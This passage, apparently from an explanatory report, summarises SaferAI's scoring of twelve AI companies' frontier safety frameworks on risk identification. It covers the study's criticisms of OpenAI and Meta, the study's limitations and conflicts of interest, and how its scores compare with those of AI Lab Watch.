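If a company adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion, it would score 47% for identifying risks. OpenAI did best partly because it divides the dangers of autonomy into several research areas. Meta scored highest for modeling how harm could occur, at 41%. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

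Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing selection criteria, but find that neither company explains why the risks it excludes don't meet those criteria. This criticism is fair for OpenAI's decision on persuasion, but slightly unfair for nuclear weapons and autonomy, where OpenAI gave partial reasons.

SaferAI assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises or whether the promised measures work, so the low scores don't show that the companies' practices are equally weak. It deliberately used a demanding standard from older industries. It also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third overall. The assessment predates the second version of Meta's framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy.

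SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final figures don't show how often they would have agreed independently. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind overall, at 21% to 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the evidence used, since other assessors also considered material such as published safety research. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a result can find the judgment behind it. OpenAI and Meta have not published comparable reasoning for the risks they left off their lists.
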